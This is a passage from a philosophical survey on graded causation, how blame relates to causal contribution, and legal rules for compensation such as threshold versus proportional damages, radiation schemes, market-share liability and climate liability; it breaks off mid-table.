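A pluralist accepts all the measures. Baron and colleagues quote a later article in which Kaiserman says that "more of a cause" can express various measures, and that one is better than another only for a particular application. Baron and colleagues object that if causation is a single relation, such as counterfactual dependence, it is unclear why measures of energy or distance in time should count as degrees of causation. If instead each measures a different kind of causation, there are far more kinds than even pluralists usually accept. Ned Hall, for example, distinguishes only two, making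 a difference and producing an effect.

The objection is less damaging than it looks, because a pluralist can say that one relation has several measurable aspects. Cities can be compared by population or by area, and both are measures of size, although there are not two kinds of city. But the comparison also supports Baron and colleagues' practical advice, since someone who asks which city is bigger may need to say which measure they mean.

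### Combining the measures

A supporter might try to combine the various measures into one overall degree. Baron and colleagues argue that this is impossible, because the method would have to meet four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* It works for every combination of rankings on the separate dimensions.
- *Weak Pareto.* A cause that ranks above another on every dimension also ranks above it overall.
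- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The overall order of two causes depends only on where those two stand on each dimension, and not on any third cause.
- *No dictator.* No single dimension always decides the overall order.

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one complete and consistent ranking can meet all four conditions. Baron and colleagues replace voters with dimensions of causal contribution, and candidates with causes. They argue that degrees of causation would have to provide a complete ranking of causes to settle who is more responsible, and conclude that nothing can provide one.

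The following invented figures for three co-authors, D, E and F, show how the trouble arises.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ideas | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Share of the hours | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the words | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Average | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25% |

Suppose we look only at who ranks above whom, and let the majority of dimensions decide. D beats E on ideas and words, E beats F on ideas and hours, and F beats D on hours and words. These results are circular, so there is no overall ranking. By Arrow's theorem, every other method based on rankings alone must also break one of the conditions.

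But the table shows how much the authors differ as well as how they rank, and averaging the shares puts D first, E second and F last. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out methods that use the sizes of these differences. Baron and colleagues even word the independence condition in terms of the "values" of two causes on each dimension, which would allow a method to use those sizes, whereas Arrow's own condition allows it to use only the order of the causes.

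Averaging shares still breaks the independence condition, because a share depends on what everyone else did. Suppose D worked 20 hours, E 50 and F 30. If F had worked only 10 hours, D's share of the hours would be 25% and E's would be 62.5%. The averages would then be 40% for D and 40.8% for E, so E would overtake D even though neither had done anything differently. Baron and colleagues rightly find such a result implausible.

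The problem disappears when each cause has a score on a fixed scale. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) both run from 0 to 1, and their average meets all four conditions as Baron and colleagues word them. In the earlier forest fire example, the dry brush had a PN of 1 and a PS of 0.28, while the match had a PN of 0.80 and a PS of 0.88. The averages are 0.64 for the brush and 0.84 for the match, so the match ranks above the brush whatever a third cause scores.

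A common scale isn't strictly required either. If we multiply each author's hours by the number of words they wrote, the ranking is the same whether we measure time in hours or minutes. But a product gives 0 to anyone who has 0 on one dimension, such as an author who supplied the central idea but wrote nothing.

Arrow's theorem therefore does not show that overall degrees of causation are impossible. It applies fully only where the dimensions give just a ranking, as they might if we could say which author had better ideas but not how much better. Where there are numbers, the difficulty is choosing their weights. The match outranks the brush unless necessity gets more than about three-quarters of the weight, and nothing about the fire determines what the weight should be. The co-author example makes the same point, which is a stronger argument than the theorem.

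Responsibility probably doesn't require a complete ranking either. Baron and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would also rule out degrees of responsibility. They reply that responsibility has many varieties, including legal, moral and fiduciary, and that people don't generally combine them into one. But a single variety can also have several dimensions. In their example, legal responsibility for the bankruptcy may depend on both how negligent a director was and how much the director lost. If legal responsibility can come in degrees even when some pairs of directors have no clear order, causation can also come in degrees without a complete ranking.

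A partial ranking can still be useful. We can rank one cause above another when it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, and leave other pairs unranked. D, E and F would be unranked relative to each other, but all three would rank above a fourth author who only checked one reference. This isn't enough for a judge who has to assign every defendant a share of the damages. The judge would need a further reason to choose a particular measure. The purpose of the law could provide one, and the judge wouldn't have to assume that the measure shows who was really more of a cause.

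### Several measures at once

Illari and colleagues accept that there are several conflicting measures of causal degree, but deny that this is a reason to give up the idea that causation has degrees. They compare these measures with measures of diet quality. Nutrition researchers use several, such as a healthy eating index or the amount of ultra-processed food a person eats, and disagree about what counts as ultra-processed. None is uniquely correct, yet researchers agree that a poor diet causes many chronic diseases, and people can use any of the measures to decide what to eat.

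Their medical example is a method that Christopher Merck and Samantha Kleinberg developed in 2016. It measures how much exercise or a meal changed the probability, timing and severity of an episode of low blood glucose. A patient can choose which of these effects to act on. One who cannot avoid an episode may still want to know what would delay it or make it milder. When there are dozens of causes, such scores help people choose what to mention or change, without anyone having to decide which of the three scores is the real degree of causation.

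The diet comparison works best when different measures broadly agree. If one cause of an illness scores far above the rest on every reasonable measure, it hardly matters which measure a doctor uses. But PN and PS rank the match and the dry brush in opposite orders, so anyone selecting the more important cause has to choose a measure first.

Baron and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They agree that causes differ in how much they affect probability, timing and severity, and that these differences matter. They would add that the patient is choosing among effects on glucose, and gains nothing from calling each effect a degree of causation. Illari and colleagues think it is better to ask whether we should explain degrees away than whether we can. They find good reason to keep a notion that people already use in reasoning and that helps scientists deal with many causes at once.

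### Concessions and remaining disagreements

The two sides disagree less than their main claims suggest. Illari and colleagues explicitly take no position on the metaphysics of degrees, and they agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility. Demirtas separates the claim that causation has degrees from the proportionality principle, which ties responsibility to causal contribution, and allows that the principle may be false. These concessions protect degrees of causation from objections about blame, but they also give up one of the main reasons for positing them.

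Baron and colleagues don't claim to refute theories of causation that directly imply degrees, such as Lewis's theory of influence. They accept that causation has degrees if such a theory is correct for other reasons, but they deny that implying degrees is itself evidence for the theory. They also accept every graded feature that their opponents measure. Their argument therefore doesn't count against calculating a probability of necessity or a degree of responsibility, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the one true amount of causation.

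The two sides still dispute whether these features deserve a common name, and whether there is a fact about which cause was greater overall when the features conflict. The first question depends partly on how much a shared label helps people think. On the second, the burden is on anyone who claims there is such a fact, because a combined score can always produce an answer, but its weights need a justification. People who say the causes can't be compared overall avoid that burden, as do people who rank them for a stated purpose. For example, someone who wants to prevent fires can rank dry brush above the match for that purpose, whether or not it was more of a cause.

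## Whether blame should follow the causal score

People often rank causes to assign blame, and it seems natural to blame someone more if they contributed more to a harm. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017) turns this thought into the proportionality principle: an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to the agent's causal contribution to it. The principle applies only when comparing people who are alike in their knowledge, intentions and freedom to choose. Someone who acted under duress, or could not have known what would happen, may contribute a great deal and deserve no blame.

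### The Moral Difference Puzzle

Bernstein tests the principle on two versions of the case of the two assassins, who don't know about each other. In one version either bullet is enough to kill the victim, and in the other the victim is unusually hardy, so both bullets are needed. Bernstein asks whether each assassin is more, less or equally responsible when one bullet is enough, and calls this the Moral Difference Puzzle.

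Although the assassins do and intend the same things in both versions, Bernstein denies that they are equally responsible in both, because that would separate responsibility from what people actually cause. But it is unclear in which version they are more responsible, because sufficiency and necessity conflict here as they do in Sartorio's shootings. Judged by sufficiency, each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough, but judged by necessity, each contributes more when the victim is hardy.

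Bernstein finds no principled rule for choosing between these readings, and argues in *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy* that if causation is indeterminate, so is moral responsibility. Either reading also makes responsibility partly a matter of luck, which Bernstein calls "proportionality luck", because the assassins can't control how hardy the victim is.

Bernstein also doubts that the leading theories of causation measure the right thing for blame. Suppose a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician breaks into the control system and presses the launch button. The scientist transfers far more energy to the weapon, but the politician seems more responsible for the launch.

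In another of Bernstein's examples, Joe needs $800 for rent. Two friends owe him $300 each and two others owe him $500 each, but nobody pays, and he loses his home. The friends who owe $500 seem more responsible. Neither simple counterfactual theories nor degree of responsibility can express this difference. Degree of responsibility gives all four friends 1/2, because each would become decisive if one suitable friend paid. The Shapley value does better, giving 1/3 to each friend who owes $500 and 1/6 to each who owes $300.

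### Five polluted rivers

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) defend the proportionality principle in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*. They grant that degrees taken from an existing theory of causation may give the wrong results about blame, so they ask what properties a measure of causal contribution would need for the principle to work. They start with cases where responsibility seems easier to judge than in the assassins' case.

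In each case, companies dump chemicals into a river and a species of fish dies out. Ten units are just enough to kill the fish. The table applies several scores to the five cases. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs give no formula for closeness to sufficiency, so the last column uses a simple one, the amount a company dumped divided by the lethal amount, up to a maximum of 1.

| Units dumped | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value, companies as players | Shapley value, units as players | Closeness to sufficiency |
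|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 9, B 1 | A 1, B 1 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 9/10, B 1/10 | A 9/10, B 1/10 |
| A 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5, B 5 | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| A 10, B 10 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| A 10, B 10, C 10 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1 each |

When company A dumps nine units of a chemical and company B dumps one, A seems more responsible for the fish dying, even though the fish would have survived if either company had dumped nothing. A also seems more responsible when it dumps all ten units than when it dumps only five. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs conclude that a measure must not give causes the same value just because each is necessary. It may still give them the same value for another reason, such as the companies dumping equal amounts.

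Their other condition, drawn from the last two rows, is that a cause's score must not fall merely because someone adds further independent causes. A does the same thing whether one or two other companies also dump a lethal amount, and seems equally responsible in both cases. The condition is limited to independent causes because if B's chemicals partly neutralised A's, so that A's ten units had the effect of only five, A's contribution would be smaller.

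Degree of responsibility fails both conditions. The Shapley value also fails them when the players are companies, because symmetry gives two necessary companies equal scores whatever amounts they dumped. Treating the units as players instead and adding up each company's scores fixes this, giving A 9/10 and B 1/10. The same change works less well for degree of responsibility. Each of the ten units is decisive and scores 1, so the company totals are 9 and 1, which are in the right order but no longer on a scale from 0 to 1.

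Counting units doesn't stop A's share from falling when more companies are added. A supplies ten of twenty units when two companies each dump a lethal ten units, and ten of thirty when three do. When the players are units, a company's Shapley value is the amount it dumped divided by the total dumped, while its closeness to sufficiency is the amount it dumped divided by the amount needed. The two scores are the same if the companies together dump exactly ten units, and differ if they dump more.

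Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs therefore recommend closeness to sufficiency for judging responsibility. But this measure can't identify the causes. Billy's throw was enough to break the bottle, and Alice's bad credit was enough for the bank to refuse her, yet neither was a cause. So we first need a binary definition to decide which inputs to score.

We also have to decide what counts as background. Given A's nine units, B's single unit is enough to kill the fish. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs hold the circumstances fixed when they compare causes, so they have to exclude the other company's chemicals from those circumstances, or both companies would score 1.

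### Responsibility as a pie

The condition about added causes rests on rejecting what Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy", the idea that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility for people to divide. If that were so, A's share would fall from a half to a third when another company joined in. Kaiserman replies that A's responsibility depends only on A, the outcome and the relations between them. Two people can therefore each be fully responsible for the same death. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman pointed out in 1985 that if numbers diluted responsibility, wrongdoers could easily reduce their own by inviting more people to take part.

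This is a strong objection to measuring blame with shares of a fixed total, although a court that has to divide a fixed loss has a different task. The objection also applies to degree of responsibility, which has no fixed total. If a hundred companies each dump a lethal amount, each scores only 1/100.

Scoring by closeness to sufficiency still leaves some easy ways to reduce one's blame. A company that was going to dump ten units could invite nine others to share the work. If each dumped one unit, each would score 1/10, and the fish would still die. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs can reply that the company now does less. That reply doesn't work for the assassins, because each fires the same shot whether or not the victim can survive one bullet. Yet an assassin's score falls from 1 to 1/2 if the victim can. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs accept that their principle allows for this kind of luck, and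 leave open whether that is a problem.

### The landslide as a counterexample

Chockler and Halpern built their score on the opposite intuition, that a voter in an 11–0 landslide is less responsible for the result than one in a 6–5 race. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs try to explain this intuition away by appealing to what is normal. If a thousand companies all pollute a river, each may seem to be following an accepted practice. It is also harder to do the right thing when nobody else does, as with cutting one's greenhouse gas emissions. Both might partly excuse each company without reducing its causal contribution.

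This explanation suits polluters better than voters, because voting for the winner needs no excuse. It is also doubtful in Bernstein's example of a hundred assassins who each press a button that would be enough to kill the victim. Many people feel that the large number lessens each assassin's responsibility. One could test the explanation by adding that none of the assassins knows about the others. They then couldn't be following a common practice, so if people still felt that each was less responsible, normality would not be the reason.

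Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs also adapt an argument from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. If either of two causes was enough for an effect, knowing that one occurred lets us predict and explain the effect just as well as if the other had been absent. They infer that adding the other cause should not lower the score. This is convincing for prediction, which depends on sufficiency. But people also want to learn from explanations what would have prevented an outcome, and an extra sufficient cause makes a great difference to that.

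### The power to prevent an outcome

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's own solution to the Moral Difference Puzzle provides a better reply to the election example. They hold that each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough. But each of the hardy victim's assassins could have prevented the death by not shooting, and people deserve extra blame for not preventing a death they could have prevented. Other things are therefore not equal between the two versions, so the proportionality principle doesn't settle which assassins are more responsible overall.

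They treat this power as all or nothing. When three assassins each fire a fatal bullet, each seems no less responsible than if there were only two, although each shot is further from being necessary. The power can also exist without a necessary act. If one of two assassins could have held fire and also stopped the other, that assassin seems more responsible, although the shot itself is no closer to being necessary.

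The same distinction explains the elections. Any one of the winning voters could have prevented the result in the 6–5 race, but not in the landslide. Closeness to sufficiency can be the same in both, since every winning vote supplies one of the six needed for a majority. On this account, a winning voter in a 7–4 election should be no more responsible than one in the landslide, because neither could have changed the result alone. Degree of responsibility gives them 1/2 and 1/6 respectively, so comparing these two elections tests the two views better than comparing the 6–5 race with the landslide.

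Lagnado and colleagues studied such cases in team games. When an indispensable player failed, participants held that player less responsible if two teammates' results would also have had to change for the team to win than if only one would. In both situations, the player's failure was enough for the team to lose, and the player could not have prevented the loss alone. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports further support from the triangle-counting game, where Chockler and Halpern's score predicted people's judgements better than a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's answer was from the correct number.

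These results suggest that the intuition behind the score depends on more than who could have prevented the outcome. They don't refute Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, who ask which measure people should use, not which one they do use. When several players fail, the task may also look difficult, which would give participants a reason to excuse each player. To rule this out, an experiment would have to tell participants how hard the task was and vary the number of failures separately.

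### Knowledge, difficulty and intention

Even a perfect measure of causal contribution would leave out much of what matters for blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and alternative actions from their scores. They say that President Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done.

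Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, cite a real election in Kentucky in which a city council candidate and his rival tied at 669 votes each. His wife had not voted. Her vote would have won him the seat, so her omission would get a degree of responsibility of 1. But he did not blame her. She worked nights and was training as a nurse, and when she called him ten minutes before the polls closed, he told her not to bother.

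Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), add knowledge and difficulty to the calculation. They compare an action a with each alternative a′ that the agent could have chosen:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = [P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)] × (N − extra cost of a′)/N

The first bracket counts as 0 if it is negative, and the extra cost counts as 0 if a′ has a lower cost than a. N is a number larger than the cost of any alternative. The *degree of blameworthiness* is the highest result over all the alternatives.

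The probabilities are those from before the action. As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, they don't have to be the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, but we can use the probability the driver should have given it.

The costs represent difficulty, danger or sacrifice. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom dies, when Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. If we set the cost of Bob's life at 99 and N at 100, Bob's blameworthiness is 1 × (100 − 99)/100 = 0.01. If a phone call with a cost of 1 would also have saved Tom, Bob's blameworthiness rises to 0.99. The result depends heavily on N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit is somewhat subjective. With N at 1,000, Bob's blameworthiness for not sacrificing himself would be about 0.90.

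The score also depends on which outcome we ask about. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing, and pulling a lever would cut one person's chance of death to 0.2 but would not help the other five. If pulling the lever has no downside, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for that one person's death and 0 for the other five deaths.

This measure resolves the puzzle of the two assassins. If each was certain that one bullet would kill and that the victim would otherwise live, each has a blameworthiness of 1, however hardy the victim turns out to be. An assassin who misses is also as blameworthy as one who kills, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a further component of moral responsibility. Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, uses cases from Bernstein and Sartorio to argue similarly that blameworthiness does not depend on a person's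 causal relation to an outcome, even if responsibility for the outcome does.

But the formula makes the problem of inviting friends worse. Suppose each company that dumps ten units into the river thinks that every other company has a 90% chance of doing the same, independently of the rest. With one other company, holding back would lower the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.9, so each company's blameworthiness is 0.1, ignoring costs. With two others, holding back would lower the chance only to 0.99, so each company's blameworthiness is 0.01. Adding the third company cuts A's blameworthiness by nine-tenths, while A's degree of responsibility falls only from 1/2 to 1/3.

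Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice this problem in an example about overfishing. If each of many fishermen has good reason to expect the others to overfish, each may get much less than an equal share of the blame, although together they destroy the stock. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, and think Chockler and Halpern's scores may help divide that blame among the fishermen. But those scores also fall as more people join in, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the question to further research.

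Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from degree of blameworthiness. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had their action made no difference to it. Suppose Louis bombs a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus and get an inheritance, and the bomb is certain to kill Rufus's companion Sibella too. Louis would still have planted the bomb if it could harm only Rufus, but not if it could harm only Sibella, so he intends only Rufus's death. His degree of blameworthiness is the same for both deaths, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not propose a formula for combining it with intention.

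## Thresholds and proportional shares in compensation

A court awarding compensation has to convert a causal judgement into a sum of money. Under a threshold rule, the claimant receives the whole loss if a causal number is high enough and nothing otherwise. Under a proportional rule, the claimant receives a fraction of the loss equal to that number. The number may be the probability that the defendant caused the harm at all, or the size of a contribution that the defendant certainly made. Civil courts ordinarily apply a threshold to the probability, because claimants must show that their case is more likely than not true.

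### A hundred equal claims

Suppose a hundred people near a factory develop the same illness, and each loses $100,000. Pollution from the factory caused forty of the illnesses, but no test can show which forty, so each claim has a 40% probability of causation. All hundred claims fail under the more-likely-than-not rule, while each person gets $40,000 under a proportional rule.

| | More likely than not | Proportional |
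|---|---|---|
| Payment to each claimant | $0 | $40,000 |
| Total the factory pays | $0 | $4 million |
| Harm the factory caused | $4 million | $4 million |
| Claimants who get the right amount | 60 | 0 |
| Overpayments and underpayments added together | $4 million | $4.8 million |

Under the proportional rule, the factory pays exactly for the harm its pollution caused. Under the threshold rule, it would save nothing in damages by spending $1 million on filters that prevented all forty illnesses. If the probability were 60%, the threshold rule would deter too much, since the factory would pay $10 million for $6 million of harm. These errors cancel out for a defendant who faces as many claims at 60% as at 40%, but not for one whose pollution always raises the risk by the same moderate amount.

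The threshold rule is more accurate for individuals if we measure error in total dollars. It underpays forty people by $100,000 each and treats the other sixty correctly. The proportional rule underpays forty people by $60,000 each and overpays sixty by $40,000 each, which adds up to a larger error. But if we square each error before adding, to give large errors more weight, the proportional rule's total is 40% lower. Squaring seems better when a claimant who gets nothing faces ruin.

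Proportional payment can cost more to run because it makes weak claims worth bringing. If each claim costs $10,000 to process, paying $5,000 to someone with a 5% probability makes little sense, so a proportional scheme needs a minimum. A threshold gives both sides reason to spend heavily on experts in cases near 50%, where one percentage point can be worth $100,000, compared with $1,000 under the proportional rule.

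### Doubling the risk

Probabilities of causation often come from epidemiological studies, which compare how often exposed and unexposed people fall ill. The excess share, (RR − 1)/RR, is above one half only when the relative risk (RR) is above 2. A relative risk of 5/3 gives the 40% in the factory example. Some courts have therefore treated a doubled risk as the test of whether causation is more likely than not. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US appeals court required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to present evidence that it had more than doubled the risk.

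The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have disputed this use of relative risk since the late 1980s. They object mainly that an exposure can hasten a disease that would have occurred later anyway. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 exposed workers develop a cancer by age 70, compared with 30 of every 1,000 similar unexposed workers. The excess share is 20/50, or 40%. But if the exposure also brought the other 30 cancers forward by five years, it contributed to all 50. The totals at age 70 are the same either way, so the exposure could have contributed to anywhere from 40% to 100% of the cancers.

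A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't show that causation is unlikely. Hastening a cancer by five years also does less harm than causing one that would never otherwise have occurred. Greenland and Robins have suggested basing compensation on expected years of life lost, which studies can estimate without establishing whose disease the exposure hastened.

An average can also hide differences between people. A relative risk of 1.5 across a workforce could mean that the exposure triples the risk for a susceptible quarter of the workers and does nothing to the rest. If the workers' risks were otherwise equal, a claimant known to be susceptible would have an excess share of two-thirds, well above the threshold. A rule based only on the central estimate also ignores uncertainty, since a study that estimates a relative risk of 1.8 may be compatible with 0.9 or 3.6.

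### Two radiation schemes

In 2000, the US Congress created a compensation programme for people who had worked on nuclear weapons, and it dealt with this uncertainty by favouring the claimant. The programme's "probability of causation" is the same excess share, as CDC's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)* shows. The federal regulations, eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation Under the Energy Employees Occupational Illness* (2002), require officials to use a computer program that models 33 cancers, mostly from data on Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Because the worker's dose, the effects of low doses and the differences between Japanese and American populations are uncertain, the program produces a range of possible probabilities, and officials take the value at the 99th percentile. If that value is at least 50%, the claimant receives the standard payment of $150,000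 plus medical costs, however far above 50% it is.

The programme can therefore pay someone whose cancer probably had nothing to do with radiation. Greater uncertainty also makes a claim more likely to succeed. Suppose two workers each have a best estimate of 20%, but one has good dose records and a 99th percentile of 35%, while the other has poor records and a 99th percentile of 55%. Only the second worker gets paid. This is defensible when the government kept the records, since the worker should not suffer for gaps in them, but it means that better science can reduce the number of successful claims.

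Other rules also favour claimants. If doctors find a secondary cancer but can't tell where it began, officials use whichever likely site gives the highest probability. Workers in a designated group don't need a probability calculation if they have one of the specified cancers. The generous percentile also affected which diseases officials would consider. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2012) added chronic lymphocytic leukaemia to the programme, its advisory board supported the change despite limited evidence that radiation causes the disease, citing the law's use of the 99th percentile.

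British nuclear employers and unions set up a voluntary compensation scheme in 1982, after lawsuits over workers' cancers proved slow and expensive. According to Prospect's *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases (CSRLD)* (2026), a notice to union members, payments begin at a causation probability of 20% and usually rise in steps as the probability increases. The calculation also includes "generosity" factors that the unions negotiated. Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, records 75 successful cases between 1982 and the end of 1997.

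The invented figures below show how the three systems can treat the same people differently, leaving aside the British generosity factors.

| Best estimate | 99th percentile | Ordinary court | US programme | UK scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | nothing | full payment | nothing |
| 25% | 45% | nothing | nothing | lower payment |
| 60% | 80% | full payment | full payment | higher payment |

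The American scheme is more generous to people whose risk is very uncertain, and the British scheme is more generous to people whose risk is moderate and well established. Both depend on knowing roughly what dose a worker received. Pinks and Frusher, in *The Compensation Culture*, note that British employers had to keep some workers' records for only two years, and that fires, floods and office moves have destroyed others. The British scheme's members have agreed protocols for estimating lifetime doses from job histories and other evidence when records are missing.

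### When nobody can identify the source

Sometimes a claimant can prove which product caused an illness but not who supplied it. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), decided by the California Supreme Court, concerned DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages that caused cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years Judith Sindell could not show whose pills her mother had taken. If no company had sold more than half of the drug, none would have been liable under a more-likely-than-not rule.

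The court instead allowed claimants to recover from each company according to its market share, unless the company could prove that it had not made the pills. The claimants had to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. A company with 30% of the market would pay 30% of each award. It would usually pay people it had not harmed, but over many cases its payments would roughly match the harm it had done. This reasoning works for DES because the companies sold essentially the same drug. If one company's pills had been twice as dangerous, its market share would understate its share of the harm. In 1988, the California court added that a company owes only its own share, so claimants bear the loss from any manufacturers they can't sue.

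British courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually decades after exposure. A worker exposed by several employers can't show which exposure was responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let such workers recover damages from an employer that had materially increased their risk. In *Barker v Corus*, in May 2006, the Lords held that each employer had to pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. One of the men in that case had been exposed while working for two companies, one of which had since become insolvent, and while self-employed.

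Parliament reversed the result within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a mesothelioma victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. The difference matters because many of the employers no longer exist. If three employers each created a third of the risk and two are insolvent, the victim recovers a third of the loss under *Barker* and all of it under the Act.

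The Act covers only mesothelioma. *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016) concerned a man who died of lung cancer after several employers had exposed him to asbestos. The six that his family sued had accounted for 35.2% of the exposure, and the Court of Appeal held each liable only for its own share. The same employer can therefore owe all of one worker's loss and a small part of another's, depending on which cancer the asbestos caused. This difference exists because Parliament chose to protect one group of victims from insolvent employers and left the proportional rule in place for others, not because of anything about causation.

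### Partial liability

In these cases, shares are used because no one knows who caused the harm. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) defends shares even when the causes are known, arguing that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to the loss. This rule would replace "proximate cause", the legal requirement that a wrong not be too remote from the harm.

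The classic example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A guard carelessly helped a man board a moving train, the man dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion knocked over scales at the far end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. The guard's carelessness passed the but-for test as a cause of her injury, but the court held that the railroad was not liable. The usual explanation is that nobody could have foreseen this kind of injury.

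Kaiserman argues that foreseeability alone can't determine which harms a wrongdoer must pay for. Suppose Hussein runs a red light and breaks Idris's arm in a collision, and Idris therefore puts off moving house. Years later, another driver breaks Idris's arm at the same junction. Idris would have been living elsewhere if Hussein had stopped, and a broken arm in a collision is the kind of harm that running a red light risks. Yet Hussein should not have to pay for the second broken arm.

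Kaiserman's formula for causal contribution explains both cases, because the guard's carelessness made Palsgraf's injury only very slightly likely, and running the light did little to make the second broken arm likely. Kaiserman prefers to let liability vary with the contribution, because an all-or-nothing rule that required some minimum contribution would make liability jump from nothing to the full loss at an arbitrary point.

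Some laws already divide losses in a similar way. Since 1945, English courts have been able to reduce damages when the claimant was partly at fault. In the early 2000s, Australia introduced proportionate liability for some claims against several wrongdoers. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, the claimant can recover everything from any one wrongdoer.

Kaiserman uses two cases to compare the rules. In the first, Big Corp and Little Corp each negligently start a small fire. Neither fire would have done much damage alone, but together they burn down Greta's house. If Big Corp's contribution is 0.4, it owes 40% of her loss and Little Corp owes 60%. In the second, each company starts a fire large enough to destroy the house, and the fires reach it at the same time. Each company is then fully liable, so Greta can recover the whole loss from either, though she can't collect twice.

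This result follows from a formula that measures closeness to sufficiency, but it is awkward for a theory of compensation. When both small fires were needed, either company could have saved the house by replacing its equipment, yet each pays only part of the loss. Each is liable for all of it when either fire was enough, although neither company could have saved the house alone. A lawyer who thinks compensation should depend on what a defendant could have prevented would want the reverse.

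The more familiar objection is that if Little Corp has gone bankrupt, Greta must bear 60% of her loss, although Big Corp could easily pay. Kaiserman replies that this is a problem of distributive justice, meaning how a society should spread burdens, and that the state should deal with it. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has the corrective purpose of making wrongdoers repair the wrongs they did. If lightning had burned down the house instead, Greta might deserve help just as much, but Big Corp would not owe it.

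The comparison with lightning is weak, because Big Corp's negligence contributed to the fire, and the house would have survived without that negligence. So one can argue, without appealing to anyone's wealth, that repairing the wrong means paying for the whole house. Kaiserman's reply works only if one already accepts that a partial contribution creates only a partial duty. Kaiserman also allows that an "incoherent" tort system might be preferable in a world where the state doesn't look after victims, which was roughly Parliament's position on mesothelioma.

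Critics also complain that a company may escape punishment. If Greta recovers everything from Big Corp after the two large fires, Little Corp pays nothing. Kaiserman answers that punishment belongs to criminal law, and for the same reason would exclude blameworthiness from the calculation, although English courts consider both a party's "causative potency" and its fault. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* recommends combining a causal comparison, based on counterfactual similarity, with the broader notion of comparative responsibility in a model American law. That is closer to what courts do, but a judge must decide how much each element counts.

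Proportional shares would also let two people who plan a killing halve what each owes by inflicting wounds that are fatal only in combination. Kaiserman suggests treating the two as one group agent that is liable for the whole death. This closes the loophole for people who plan together, but another rule is then needed to divide the debt between them.

Natural causes may be a greater problem than conspiracies. Kaiserman's *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) gives an example in which the chance of an effect is 0.9 given one cause and 0.2 given the other, so their contributions are about 0.82 and 0.18. Suppose the first cause is the driver's drunkenness in Kaiserman's car crash and the second is the rainstorm. An injured pedestrian could recover only the driver's share, 82% of the loss. If the court treats the rain as part of the background, the driver owes everything. Kaiserman accepts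 that choosing the background may involve questions of legal policy, so the formula can't remove those questions from decisions about liability.

### Climate damage from single companies

Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, and no single company emitted more than a small part of them. Early proposals for climate liability used the excess share. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, two-thirds of the risk is due to warming, and emitters could divide two-thirds of the damage according to their emissions. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, take a different approach and estimate how much damage would not have occurred without one company's emissions. Their method has three steps:

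1. They run a simplified climate model with all the world's recorded emissions, and again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. They repeat this about a thousand times with different settings. On average, Chevron accounts for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.
2. They use patterns from 80 detailed climate simulations to convert global warming into changes on the five hottest days of each year in each region. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036°C hotter on average between 1991 and 2020.
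3. They convert the extra heat into lost income, using past data on heat and economic growth. In tropical regions, making the five hottest days 1°C hotter cuts that year's growth by more than a percentage point. The effect in temperate regions is modest. They assume that economies recover from a hot year within two or three years.

The results, in 2020 dollars, are as follows.

| Emitter | Loss from extreme heat, 1991–2020 | 90% range |
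|---|---|---|
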